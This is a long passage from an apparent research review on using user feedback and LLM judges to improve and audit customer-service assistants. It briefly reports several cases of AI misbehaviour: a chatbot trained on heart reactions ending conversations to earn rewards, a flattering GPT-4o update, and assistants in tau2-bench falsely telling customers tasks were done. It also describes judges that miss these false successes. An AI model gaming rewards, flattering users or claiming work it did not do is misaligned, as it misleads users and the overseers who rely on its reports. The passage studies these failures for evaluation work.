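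The team counted only two types of error, so the small traced share doesn't mean that the remaining ratings were unfounded or impossible to explain. The other 453 cases could include failed searches, invented facts, missing documents and correct answers that the employee didn't like. Shukla and colleagues conclude that search, ranking and answer writing need more work, which is plausible, but they don't report sorting those cases by cause. A thumbs-down is therefore a reason to open the log, but finding what to repair takes further work.

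An LLM judge helped look for routing errors, but only 32 of the 140 cases it flagged were real. (The paper doesn't reconcile the 32 with the 26 above.) The other 77% of its flags were wrong, but Shukla and colleagues report that figure as the rate at which the judge detected routing errors.

The team then retrained both components:

| Component | Old model, 70 billion parameters | Retrained model, 8 billion parameters |
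|---|---|---|
| Router accuracy | 96% | 96% |
| Router response time | 0.26 s | 0.08 s |
| Rewriting accuracy | 73.8% | 77.5% |
| Rewriting response time | 1.9 s | 1.1 s |

The new router is faster and cheaper, but no more accurate on this test. The old router's score may also be a poor measure of its accuracy. The team built the dataset from 32 corrections and 729 original examples, which is also the number of thumbs-up ratings. If the originals were cases the old router had handled well, it would score about 96% because of how the team assembled the data.

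For rewriting, Shukla and colleagues gave four real errors to a larger model, which generated 5,000 synthetic examples. The gain of 3.7 points is about 18 examples in a test set of 500, all generated from the same four errors. They show that the retrained system answers the vacation and RESS questions, but they don't report whether employees gave fewer thumbs-down afterwards.

### Finding the faulty step before training

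Wu and colleagues begin with the *trace*, a log of what each component of their financial customer-service system did for every request. It records how the system classified the question, which business rules matched, how the search scored the help articles and what the final model chose. The team can replay old conversations and find the step at which the system lost the right answer.

Support agents add labels when they take over an unresolved conversation. Their screen shows the customer's question, the assistant's attempted answer, up to 50 candidate articles and any evidence from the business rules. The team uses these labels to assign each failure to the component that caused it. For instance, if the right article was among the candidates but ranked too low, it becomes a positive example for the ranking component, with seven wrong articles as negatives.

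The team mined 117 pairs for preference training from failures in replayed development conversations. In 53 of them, the chosen response asks a clarifying question instead of giving the wrong article. In 26, it gives an article instead of asking a needless question, and in the other 38, it gives a better article than the rejected response. Training on only the first type could teach the model to ask every customer a clarifying question.

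Together, the preference training and the retrained ranking component raised accuracy on the 200 held-out conversations from 86.5% to 92.5%. The experiment supports both repairs, but Wu and colleagues didn't compare them with training on the same failures without first locating the cause. In a later review of 1,508 live conversations from each system, the new system was correct in 89.52% and the old one in 79.00%. The two samples came from different entry points, so differences between the customers may explain part of the gap.

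Labels from handoffs also have a blind spot. A customer who accepts a wrong answer and leaves never reaches a support agent.

### Why users miss or misread the feedback tools

In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) worked with eBay to inspect 40 products with AI features. Eight had no feedback tool for those features. Some of the others hid the tool in a menu, or showed it only when the user hovered over the reply or pressed and held the reply. The team also asked 24 eBay specialists to assess 12 products, then tested a prototype with 13 eBay users.

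All 13 participants noticed the thumbs icons below a reply, but they didn't always understand them. Some of those asked to imagine a harmful reply or a technical fault ignored the thumbs, which they took for a simple vote, and looked for a way to report the problem or reach customer support. An operator that collects only thumbs-down ratings may therefore find many irrelevant answers but few of the most serious failures.

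Users also disagreed about what they were rating. When a reply combined text with recommended products, some thought the thumbs rating applied to the products, some to everything shown and some to the feature as a whole. If a trainer treats such a rating as a judgment of the text, a good paragraph can become the rejected response in a preference pair.

The categories offered after a thumbs-down caused further errors. Users took "unsafe" to mean physical danger, and doubted they could recognise a copyright or privacy violation. Most either didn't know they could select several categories or assumed they couldn't, so a single selection is weak evidence that the reply had only one problem.

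Frik and colleagues recommend visible thumbs buttons with a bold label, optional categories alongside a text box, and a separate "Report a problem" option. The study is good evidence of how people misread these tools, but its participants were imagining problems during a paid interview, so it can't show how many people would use a better tool on an ordinary day.

### When one group complains more than another

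Even a perfectly clear feedback button would leave *selection bias*, meaning that the cases an operator collects differ systematically from the cases that occur. *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used models to sort about 21,000 ChatGPT conversations by the user's skill with AI. Among the most skilled users, 64% of conversations contained a failure, and 59% of those failures were visible in the user's reaction. Among the least skilled, 24% of conversations contained a failure, and only 12% of those failures were visible.

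Skilled users attempt harder tasks, which helps explain their higher failure rate. The rates are still a useful example, but the difference in how visible failures are comes partly from the method, because the model that rated skill counted questioning and refining the assistant's answers as signs of skill.

Suppose an assistant handles 10,000 conversations a month, 1,000 with skilled users and 9,000 with novices. A new version fails less often for skilled users and more often for novices, while each group still complains about the same share of its failures.

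| | Failures, old version | Complaints, old version | Failures, new version | Complaints, new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled users | 640 | 378 | 480 | 283 |
| Novices | 2,160 | 259 | 2,700 | 324 |
| Total | 2,800 | 637 | 3,180 | 607 |

A team watching only complaints would call the new version an improvement, because complaints fall by 5% even though failures rise by 14%. Skilled users' problems would also dominate that team's next round of preference pairs, since these users had 23% of the failures under the old version but made 59% of the complaints.

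The team could correct for this by counting each skilled user's complaint 1.7 times (1/0.59) and each novice's 8.3 times (1/0.12). That recovers the right number of failures, but it gives the right mix of problems only if the novices who complain have the same kinds of problems as those who stay silent. The team also needs to learn the complaint rates first, which requires someone to read a random sample of conversations from each group, including those that drew no complaint.

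### What happened when Meta trained on hearts

A biased signal does more damage when a model learns to maximise it. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's chatbot partly to get heart reactions, which users add by holding a finger on a message. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart.

The team chose hearts because they are clearly positive, plentiful at Meta's scale and associated with users returning. When the share of hearts on a user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The same difference in the share of thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in the share of thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These are correlations, and people who already like chatbots may both leave more hearts and return more often.

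The team next trained a model to predict the probability that a reply would get a heart. It used a million examples and raised the share with hearts to 10%, because the natural share would have given the model very few to learn from. Every reply without a heart counted as a negative example, although most users never react to anything. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average predicted score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in online tests. But the team hadn't directly trained any of those versions to earn hearts, so this doesn't show that the predictions stay reliable once a chatbot learns to exploit them.

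In the main experiment, the team kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and varied the weight on the predicted heart. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

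The 28% increase means roughly 1,280 hearts per million replies instead of 1,000. The smaller increase is less certain than its p-value of 0.034 suggests, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one user can send many.

At the highest weight, the chatbot began ending conversations for no reason, and it repeatedly said goodbye in response to a series of unclear messages. People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have one, so the chatbot had learned to end conversations. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, which would be a serious fault in customer service, where the assistant often needs an order number before it can help.

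The heart predictor was also poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised justified refusals. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the team relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high, instead of adding the two together. Thumbs ratings carry a similar risk. OpenAI said a reward based partly on them was one cause of the flattery in a GPT-4o update that it withdrew.

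### Follow-up messages as training data

A follow-up such as "shorter, please" contains more information than a click because it specifies what to change. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) was an early large-scale effort to turn such messages into preference data. GPT-4 searched 148,715 WildChat conversations for signs of user satisfaction or dissatisfaction and found them in about 12.8%. Replies that drew complaints became the rejected replies. GPT-4 then summarised what each user wanted and wrote the chosen reply to match. This produced 20,281 samples.

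Dissatisfaction was hard to identify consistently. Human experts reached a kappa of only 0.54 with each other, and GPT-4 reached 0.50 with their final labels. The preference pairs also depended heavily on the user's follow-up. Without the summary of the user's wishes, GPT-4 tended to prefer the rejected reply. The summary may have captured something a general judge would miss, or many of the original replies may have been reasonable answers to what the user had asked at that point.

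Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tested whether complaints add anything beyond the benefit of learning from a stronger model. GPT-4o-mini wrote new replies to WildChat prompts, and smaller models learned to imitate them. These are the scores for one of those models, Vicuna-7B, on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, and WildBench, a set of longer and harder requests:

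| Training data | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| New replies to random prompts | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| New replies where the first reply drew a complaint | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| The same prompts, with GPT-4o-mini shown the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Using the complaint gave the best result on short questions and the worst on hard ones, where the model did worse than before training. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to guess unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely. This fits how the data is built. If a user asks for a poem and then asks for it in the voice of a pirate, the first poem wasn't a failure, and training the model to answer the first request with the pirate version teaches it to guess. CARE avoids a similar mistake by forbidding repairs that use facts that weren't available to the assistant.

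A newer method makes smaller corrections. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, show the model the user's follow-up and measure how this changes the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) in the original reply:

$$
A_i = \log q_i - \log p_i
$$

Here p_i is the model's probability for token i given only the conversation and the reply up to that point, and q_i is its probability given the user's follow-up as well. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets "YES, water is wet" and complains about the extra words. If the complaint lowers the probability of the comma after "YES" from 0.5 to 0.05, A is log(0.05/0.5), or about −2.3, and training makes that continuation less likely. If the user had changed the subject instead, the two probabilities would be nearly equal and A would be close to 0, so training would leave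 the model almost unchanged.

The gains were modest. Training on 14,000 conversations selected for feedback raised the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval, a general test of chat replies, and from 14.0 to 15.5 on a set of hard prompts. Training on 14,000 random conversations raised the AlpacaEval score to 50.7 but lowered the hard-prompt score slightly, to 13.4. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method can't distinguish honest feedback from a user's attempts to push the model towards unsafe behaviour.

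In conversation logs, Liu and colleagues found users praising a model for complying with requests it should have refused. Complaints can be just as misleading. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on users' follow-up messages from WildChat. In their sample of 10,000, about 82% expressed no clear opinion of the previous reply, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. Some of the negative follow-ups came from users whose requests the assistant had rightly refused.

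Peng and colleagues corrected 572 of these labels, or 0.3% of a dataset of about 186,000. Without that correction, the 4-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy fell from 90.4% to 28.5% on prompts where refusing was right and rose from 72.0% to 97.0% on harmless prompts, so the uncorrected model had mostly learned to favour compliance. Customers similarly complain when a customer-service assistant correctly denies them a refund, so the operator should check those complaints against the refund policy before using any of them as preference pairs.

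## Measurements of how often LLM detectors are wrong

Most failures draw no complaint, so an operator that wants to find them has to run a detector over all its conversations, and most of those are fine. Even a low rate of false alarms then produces a large number of them. Suppose an assistant handles 100,000 conversations and fails in 2% of them. With a recall of 93.5%, the figure Meituan reported for WOWService's inspection system, a detector would find 1,870 of the 2,000 failures. Meituan published no specificity, so the values in this table are assumptions:

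| Assumed specificity | Real failures flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1,870 | 4,900 | 28% |
| 99% | 1,870 | 980 | 66% |
| 99.9% | 1,870 | 98 | 95% |

Better recall would hardly improve precision. At a specificity of 95%, a detector that caught every failure would still have a precision of 29%. If nobody reviewed its flags, most of the replies passed on for training as failures would be acceptable.

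### Estimating the true failure rate

At a specificity of 95%, the detector flags 6.77% of conversations, more than three times the true failure rate. A team can correct for this if it knows the detector's recall r and specificity s. The flag rate p combines the failures that the detector catches with the good conversations that it wrongly flags. If θ is the true failure rate, then

$$
p = r\theta + (1-s)(1-\theta) = (r+s-1)\,\theta + (1-s)
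$$

and solving for θ gives

$$
\theta = \frac{p+s-1}{r+s-1}
$$

In the example, the corrected rate is (0.0677 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.935 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0177 / 0.885 = 2%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction for screening tests in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for LLM judges.

When failures are rare, the corrected failure rate depends almost entirely on the specificity. If the team overestimated recall by five points, the formula would return 1.9% instead of 2%, but overestimating specificity by one point would raise the result to 3.1%. Labelling 200 good conversations gives the specificity only to within about three points, which is more than the failure rate itself. Labelling 5,000 reduces the uncertainty in the corrected rate to about 0.7 points either way.

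With too few labels, the correction can produce negative rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) audits systems that recommend products. For one film catalogue, the judge's specificity was based on three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction also becomes unstable when recall and specificity add up to barely more than 1, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in recall and specificity. A team should publish that interval with the corrected rate, since "2%" alone doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is.

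Teams can reuse a judge's measured recall and specificity for a new version of the assistant only if the judge errs at the same rates on that version, and training can easily change those rates. For example, if the new version has learned to phrase its false claims more cautiously, the unchanged judge would miss more of them, so its recall would fall.

Recall is harder to measure than precision because the missed failures are in conversations that the detector didn't flag. Reviewers can measure precision exactly by reading all 6,770 flagged conversations, but to estimate recall they also have to label a sample of the other 93,230, which contain the 130 missed failures. A random sample of 1,000 of these would contain one or two failures on average. If reviewers found exactly one, the number missed could plausibly be anything from a few to about 520, so recall could be between 78% and almost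 100%.

Sampling more heavily from conversations that the detector scored just below its threshold helps, as long as the team corrects for the uneven sampling when it totals the results. The labellers also shouldn't see the detector's verdict. The form in the recommender audit showed them the judge's verdict, which, according to the audit, pulls people's answers towards it.

### Reply order, length and model family

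Operators also use judges to choose the better of two replies, either to create a preference pair or to compare two versions of the assistant. These comparisons have an extra source of error, because the order in which the replies are presented can affect the judge's choice.

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four LLM judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and had to pick a winner. Reversing the order changed the winner in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout.

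The direction of this bias depended on the prompt's layout. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first-placed summary in both orders 52 times as often as it chose the second-placed one in both. When the article came after the summaries, it favoured the second-placed summary by 3.6 to 1. A team that measured its judge's order bias and then changed the prompt's layout could therefore be correcting in the wrong direction.

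The summaries were similar in quality and length, so order could affect the choice more than it would between a false refund claim and a truthful reply. But order still affects the choice when one option has a clear fault. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models chose between a research design and a copy with a planted flaw, and they often picked the sound design in only one of the two orders. In those cases, the more capable models' explanations for the correct choice identified the flaw more than 86% of the time (92% for Claude Opus 4.6). These models could evidently recognise the flaw, yet they chose the flawed design when the order was reversed.

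Judges differ greatly in how much the order of the answers affects them. On one set of summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) counted 908 order-affected comparisons for Claude Haiku 4.5, of which 87% favoured the second summary, and only 142 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with a much weaker lean. The measured bias also depends on how the verdict is read. To save money, some teams take it from the probabilities of the judge's first token instead of having the judge write an answer. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) examined 924 comparisons in which the judge would not have started with a verdict. With the shortcut, 89.7% of the verdicts reversed when the order was swapped, compared with 47.5% when the judge wrote out its answer. Accuracy hardly changed in most of their tests, so the shortcut is mainly a risk for teams auditing a judge, who might reject a usable one.

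Length also had a large effect in the *Guardian* experiment. Before Zarei and colleagues controlled for length, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a clear winner, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. After they kept every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, the longer one won 57%. The experiment had no human ratings, so some of the longer summaries may have been better. Either way, an assistant trained on these verdicts would learn to write more.

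A Qwen judge may choose Qwen's replies more often than others because they are better, so this preference alone does not show bias. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,312 judgments from four families of open-weight models, each judging replies from all four. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others suggested a bias of 16 percentage points for Qwen and none for Yi. The team then compared how the same replies fared with different judges. By that measure, Qwen and Yi each gained 7.6 points from a judge of their own family, and gains across all four families ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

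This bias can also affect a detector that grades one reply at a time. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 as judges and found that they were modestly less likely to call a reply unacceptable if it came from their own model family. But *Play Favorites* (2025) found the bias only in some models. It appeared in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was almost absent in older Claude models and was reversed in a small Llama model. An operator replacing a GPT-based assistant with one built on another model should at least have a second family of judges regrade a sample, because a gain or loss of a few points could come from the choice of judge.

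### Failures that the reply does not show

A judge may also lack the evidence it needs to detect a fault. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated support desk with seven tools and planted a single fault in each of 300 otherwise correct runs. For four of the six types of fault, the assistant's final reply was identical to the one in the correct run. For example, the assistant might refund the right amount without first checking whether the customer was eligible.

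A 14-billion-parameter judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type. It flagged the correct versions of the same runs equally often, because the request and reply were the same in both versions. Its recall plus specificity minus 1 was therefore exactly zero for these faults. A team that tested the judge only on known failures would have wrongly concluded that it could detect them.

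When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 correct runs. But 100 correct runs are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. If 5% of real traffic were faulty, the judge's precision could then be as low as 55%, compared with about 9% for the reply-only judge.

Part of the improvement came from the instructions. When the model saw every step but had to judge only the reply, the gap between its flag rates on the hidden faults and on the matching correct runs fell from 100 points to 69. The step-checking judge also missed most invented promises. It flagged only 9 of the 50 replies that contained one, and eight of those nine contained the same sentence. Mohammadi found that even a newer version of the software running the model changed the reply-only judge's flag rates. A change of prompt, model or software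 is therefore a reason to repeat the validation.

Planted faults have exact labels, but real failures are harder to label. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied 9,876 runs from tau2-bench, a public test in which assistants serve simulated airline, retail and telecom customers. In 616 of the 1,730 failed runs, the assistant told the customer it had completed the task, as the assistant did in the blender conversation.

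Advani tested how well five judges could tell these false successes from real ones, using five versions of the prompt. He measured this by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. No combination of judge and prompt exceeded 0.65, even when the judge received the official description of what the assistant should have done. The judges gave too much weight to confident wording. They rated runs that ended with phrases such as "successfully" as more complete than runs that ended with a statement that the assistant couldn't help, although both kinds had failed.

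A simple classifier based on words and word pairs, trained on labelled runs, reached a score of 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. If reviewers could read a tenth of the runs, the classifier's selection would contain 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge's. But half of the runs the classifier selected were false alarms, and its score fell to about 0.67 when Advani moved it between airline and retail service. For a similar classifier, 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new area recovered most of that loss.

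The judges in this study, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also old by now, and current models may do better. The task is another likely reason they did so much worse than Mohammadi's step-checking judge. Advani's labels require only a claim of success and a wrong final database, so in some runs the assistant probably took the wrong action rather than none. A judge has to work out the right action to notice that. Where an operator has its own order records, a rule check is still a better first choice than the judge or the classifier.

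Missing evidence can also make a judge too harsh. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), judges that read screenshots sometimes marked a completed task as failed because the change, such as a setting switched internally, didn't appear on the screen. In the same benchmark, the judge that did best on five other sets of tasks ranked ninth of 30 on AndroidWorld, 4.5 points behind the top judge there, which is a reason to choose a judge by testing it on one's own data.

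### Deciding whether a judge can replace an annotator

An accuracy figure alone doesn't settle whether a judge is good enough to replace people, since people also disagree with one another. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the question into a statistical test:

1. At least three people and the judge label the same random sample, usually 50 to 100 items.
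2. The team sets one person aside and measures, for each item, how well that person's label matches the other people's labels. It does the same for the judge's label.
3. It calculates how often the judge matched the others at least as well as the person did, and how often the person matched them at least as well as the judge did. Ties count for both.
4. A paired t-test checks whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε, for the judge's lower cost.
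5. The team repeats this for each person and adjusts the results for the number of tests.
6. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Suppose three support agents and a judge label 100 conversations, and the team compares the judge with agent A by how well each matches the other two agents. The judge matches them better on 10 conversations, agent A matches them better on 15, and the remaining 75 are ties. Counting ties for both, the judge scores 85% and agent A scores 90%. The judge has to beat agent A's score minus ε. With an ε of 0.2, that threshold is 70%, and the evidence that the judge beats it is strong (p ≈ 0.002). With an ε of 0.1, the threshold is 80%, and the evidence is too weak (p ≈ 0.16).

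Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers, because experts cost more. A judge can therefore pass while being somewhat worse than the experts, which is reasonable for bulk labelling but not for deciding refunds.

They tried the test on ten datasets with six models from Google, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral. Two of the models couldn't process images, so they missed the last two datasets. These are the results without examples in the prompt:

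| Dataset | Task | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|
| WAX | Say how two words are related | 2 of 6 |
| LGBTeen | Rate emotional support for queer young people | 2 of 6 |
| MT-Bench | Choose the better of two chatbot conversations | 0 of 6 |
| Framing | Answer yes-or-no questions on climate articles | 5 of 6 |
| CEBaB-A | Identify opinions on aspects of a restaurant | 5 of 6 |
| SummEval | Rate summaries | 0 of 6 |
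| 10k Prompts | Rate the quality of prompts | 2 of 6 |
| CEBaB-S | Guess the star rating of a restaurant review | 6 of 6 |
| Lesion | Score features of skin lesions in images | 2 of 4 |
| KiloGram | Describe abstract shapes | 1 of 4 |

In total, models passed the test in 25 of 56 attempts. No model passed on MT-Bench, the task closest to preference labelling. GPT-4o's label matched the experts' majority there in 68% of cases, while the experts agreed with each other in only 66%. Each expert had labelled only about 80 items, so a model may have failed because there was too little evidence, even if it was no worse than a person.

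Adding four labelled examples to the prompt usually helped, and two models then passed on SummEval. But on smaller samples of LGBTeen, GPT-4o beat 55% of the annotators on average without examples and 3% with them. Results also varied within SummEval, where most models passed for coherence and relevance but failed for fluency and consistency. An operator should therefore test a judge separately on each quality-inspection rule.

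The basic version of the test doesn't suit rare failures. If a random sample of 100 conversations contains two failures, a judge that never flags anything will tie with careful annotators on the other 98 and pass easily. Calderon and colleagues propose a variant for unbalanced labels, and a team could also add known failures to the sample. The test also needs people to have labelled the same items, which is rarely possible when support agents label their own cases. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws a few human labels for each item, replaces one of them with the judge's and checks whether agreement within the group gets worse. About 100 items are often enough, and LLMs passed in roughly half of the settings, depending mainly on the task.

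### Voice agents and the safety scores

Customer service gives a striking example of how much the criterion matters. In August 2026, Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, compared human ratings of 242 simulated telephone-style conversations with ratings from GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. The company behind the study, Sprinklr, sells customer-service software. Three people scored the conversations with the same definitions as the judges, and the main comparison uses one person's scores. These are the averages for the 122 telecom conversations:

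| Measure | Person | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible actions taken only after confirmation | 0.993 | 0.199 | 0.186 |
| Safety recall (confirmations requested when required) | 0.860 | 0.187 | 0.204 |
| Confirmation recall (needed clarifications requested) | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.995 |
| Turn efficiency | 0.875 | 0.963 | 0.985 |
| Goal reached after a speech-recognition error | 0.051 | 0.270 | 0.317 |

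The safety measures differed most. The other two people also gave high safety scores, never below 0.77 in telecom, so the high scores weren't just one person's view. In the retail conversations, the safety gap was much smaller, and the largest disagreement was about how often the agent recovered from errors.

The model judges were stricter on safety than the human raters by Singh and colleagues' own definitions, in which a higher score means safer behaviour, although the paper describes people as the stricter raters. The judges recorded about four in five irreversible actions as unconfirmed, while the human raters found almost none. If the judges were wrong, using them as detectors would reject a great many correct replies. If the human raters overlooked missing confirmations, the agent was changing customers' accounts without permission. The averages aren't enough to tell which happened,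 and the study doesn't report agreement on individual conversations. Finding out would require reading a few dozen of the disputed conversations alongside the tool log.

The wording of the criteria is a plausible cause. Safety recall and confirmation recall have nearly the same definition, yet both judges gave about 0.2 for one and more than 0.9 for the other. Singh and colleagues point to handoffs. When a customer's SIM card is locked, for example, the safe action is to transfer the customer to a person, but a judge may treat the transfer as a failure to finish the task. Adding a sentence about such handoffs to the rule would be easy to try before replacing the judge.

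### What the usual remedies can fix

The standard remedy for order bias is to show each pair in both orders and discard the pairs whose winner changes. This works, but treating every reversed pair as a tie throws away any real preference the judge had, and 55.4% of pairs reversed across Awuni and colleagues' judges. The remaining verdicts can also be wrong. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges agreed with the reference answer on 60% to 69% of the stable pairs, compared with 47% to 51% of the pairs that reversed. Swapping the order changes neither a reply's length nor which model wrote it, so length bias and judges' favour for their own model family remain.

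Zarei and colleagues let the judge answer "equal" and made it assess each criterion before deciding. Together, these changes cut disagreement between the orders by 44% to 65%. The judges became more consistent, but this doesn't show that they became more accurate.

Just asking a judge for reasons is less reliable. Step-by-step explanations made the judge worse in 45% of Calderon and colleagues' comparisons. Telling a judge exactly what to check helped in Mohammadi's experiment, but Advani's checklist made no difference to Claude Sonnet 4.5 on customer-service runs and lowered its score on a set of app tasks. Reasons still help a person reviewing the flag, who can check whether the cited tool call exists.

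Another idea is to hide the part of the evidence that misleads the judge. When Advani removed the assistant's closing message, Claude Sonnet 4.5's AUROC rose from 0.576 to 0.640, the best result of any judge, but DeepSeek-R1's fell slightly. Hiding a confident claim can reduce its influence, but the judge still has to work out what happened from the log.

The most expensive remedy is to add more judges and take a vote. As with Shopify's panel, its value depends on whether they make different mistakes. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, a common approximation puts the number of independent judges they are worth at

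$$
n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}
$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) compared the answers of nine models from seven families with the majority answer of 100 people on whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent judges. Their vote did no better than the best single judge, except by 0.2 points on one dataset. People also disagree about many of the items, so some of these errors are debatable. But Kohli got a similar result on preference pairs with fixed answers, where the nine were equivalent to about 2.0 independent judges. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation further.

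Newer models are more accurate but share more of their remaining errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared several panels on 400 preference pairs:

| Panel | Average accuracy (%) | Worth in independent judges | Accuracy of the vote (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66 | 2.8 | 70.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92 | 1.4 | 93.3 |
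| Six frontier models | 89 | 1.9 | 90.0 |
| All eleven (six frontier and five open-weight) | 78 | 3.8 | 91.5 |

If the three models in the second row made their errors independently, a majority vote would be wrong about 1.8% of the time. It was wrong 6.7% of the time, barely better than one judge alone. Frontier models from different providers shared errors about as much as three Gemini models did. Adding weaker models made the panel's errors more independent, but the mixed panel was less accurate than the three strongest models on these pairs. On a separate set of safety comparisons, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3% versus 68.0%. A team would have to test both panels on its own labelled cases before paying for either.

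Voting among several judges can cancel out their biases towards opposite positions, but it can't fix an ambiguous rule or a missing tool log that affects all of them. Running one judge several times helps even less. In Mohammadi's test, a majority vote of three runs caught slightly fewer faults than a single run and cost about three times as much.

*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found that 36 of 49 studies of LLM judges in healthcare didn't test for any bias, and 27 used only GPT models as judges. None tested whether the judge's verdicts stayed stable over time, so none could have detected judge drift. Li and colleagues warn that a judge with the same gaps in knowledge as the assistant will approve its mistakes, and that high agreement between models can't reveal this.

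## Studies of how judges drift after deployment and how teams correct them

Months after a team measures its judge's errors, the judge may agree with people less often, even if nobody has changed its model or prompt. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, limit the term "judge drift" to this case, in which the judge stays fixed and the stream of cases changes.

This can happen when the mix of cases changes, because a judge is better at some kinds than others. Suppose it agrees with support staff on 95% of refund conversations and 70% of handoffs. If refunds make up 90% of the traffic and handoffs the other 10%, overall agreement is 92.5%. If delivery problems push handoffs up to 40%, agreement falls to 85%, although the judge treats each kind of case as before. Users may also bring requests that the judge's prompt doesn't cover, and a retrained assistant may fail in new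 ways. Policy changes have a more direct effect. If the company cuts its refund window from 14 days to 7 and nobody edits the judge's prompt, the judge will keep approving replies that grant refunds on day ten.

An overall figure can hide problems with a judge. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) found that several judges' confidence looked reasonable across all subjects but could be well off within one. Teams should therefore track agreement separately for each type of conversation.

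Agreement can also fall because the provider updates the judge's model, or because people revise their own standard. Going back to old cases helps to separate the causes:

| What changed | Judge re-scores old cases | People relabel old cases | Judge and people on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mix of cases | Same verdicts | Same labels | Agree less |
| The judge's model or prompt | Different verdicts | Same labels | Usually agree less |
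| The policy or people's standard | Same verdicts | Different labels | Agree less |

Real results are messier, since judges and people both vary a little from one attempt to the next.

### When the judge model changes

If an assistant's scores fall, either the assistant got worse or the judge got stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) distinguishes the two using 200 fixed items that already have human labels. After every fifth live item, the current judge re-scores a randomly chosen fixed item. A change in the assistant can't affect these fixed items, so if the judge's scores move away from the human labels, the judge has changed.

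The team has to look at this comparison continually, which rules out an ordinary significance test. Twenty independent tests with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise at least one false alarm 64% of the time. In Li's experiments, a common rolling test gave a false alarm in 75% of the chat streams in which nothing had changed. Li instead keeps a running score that starts at 1. After each re-scored item, the software multiplies it by

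$$
1 + \lambda\,(q_0 - g)
$$

where g is the judge's score minus the human label, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, q₀ is the average of g at the start, and λ is a weight that depends only on earlier results. If the judge hasn't changed, this factor averages 1, and the chance that the running score ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. If the judge has become harsher, g falls and the score tends to grow. Li ran ten such scores on the chat data, two for each of five criteria, so the total risk of a false alarm was at most 10%, however often anyone looked.

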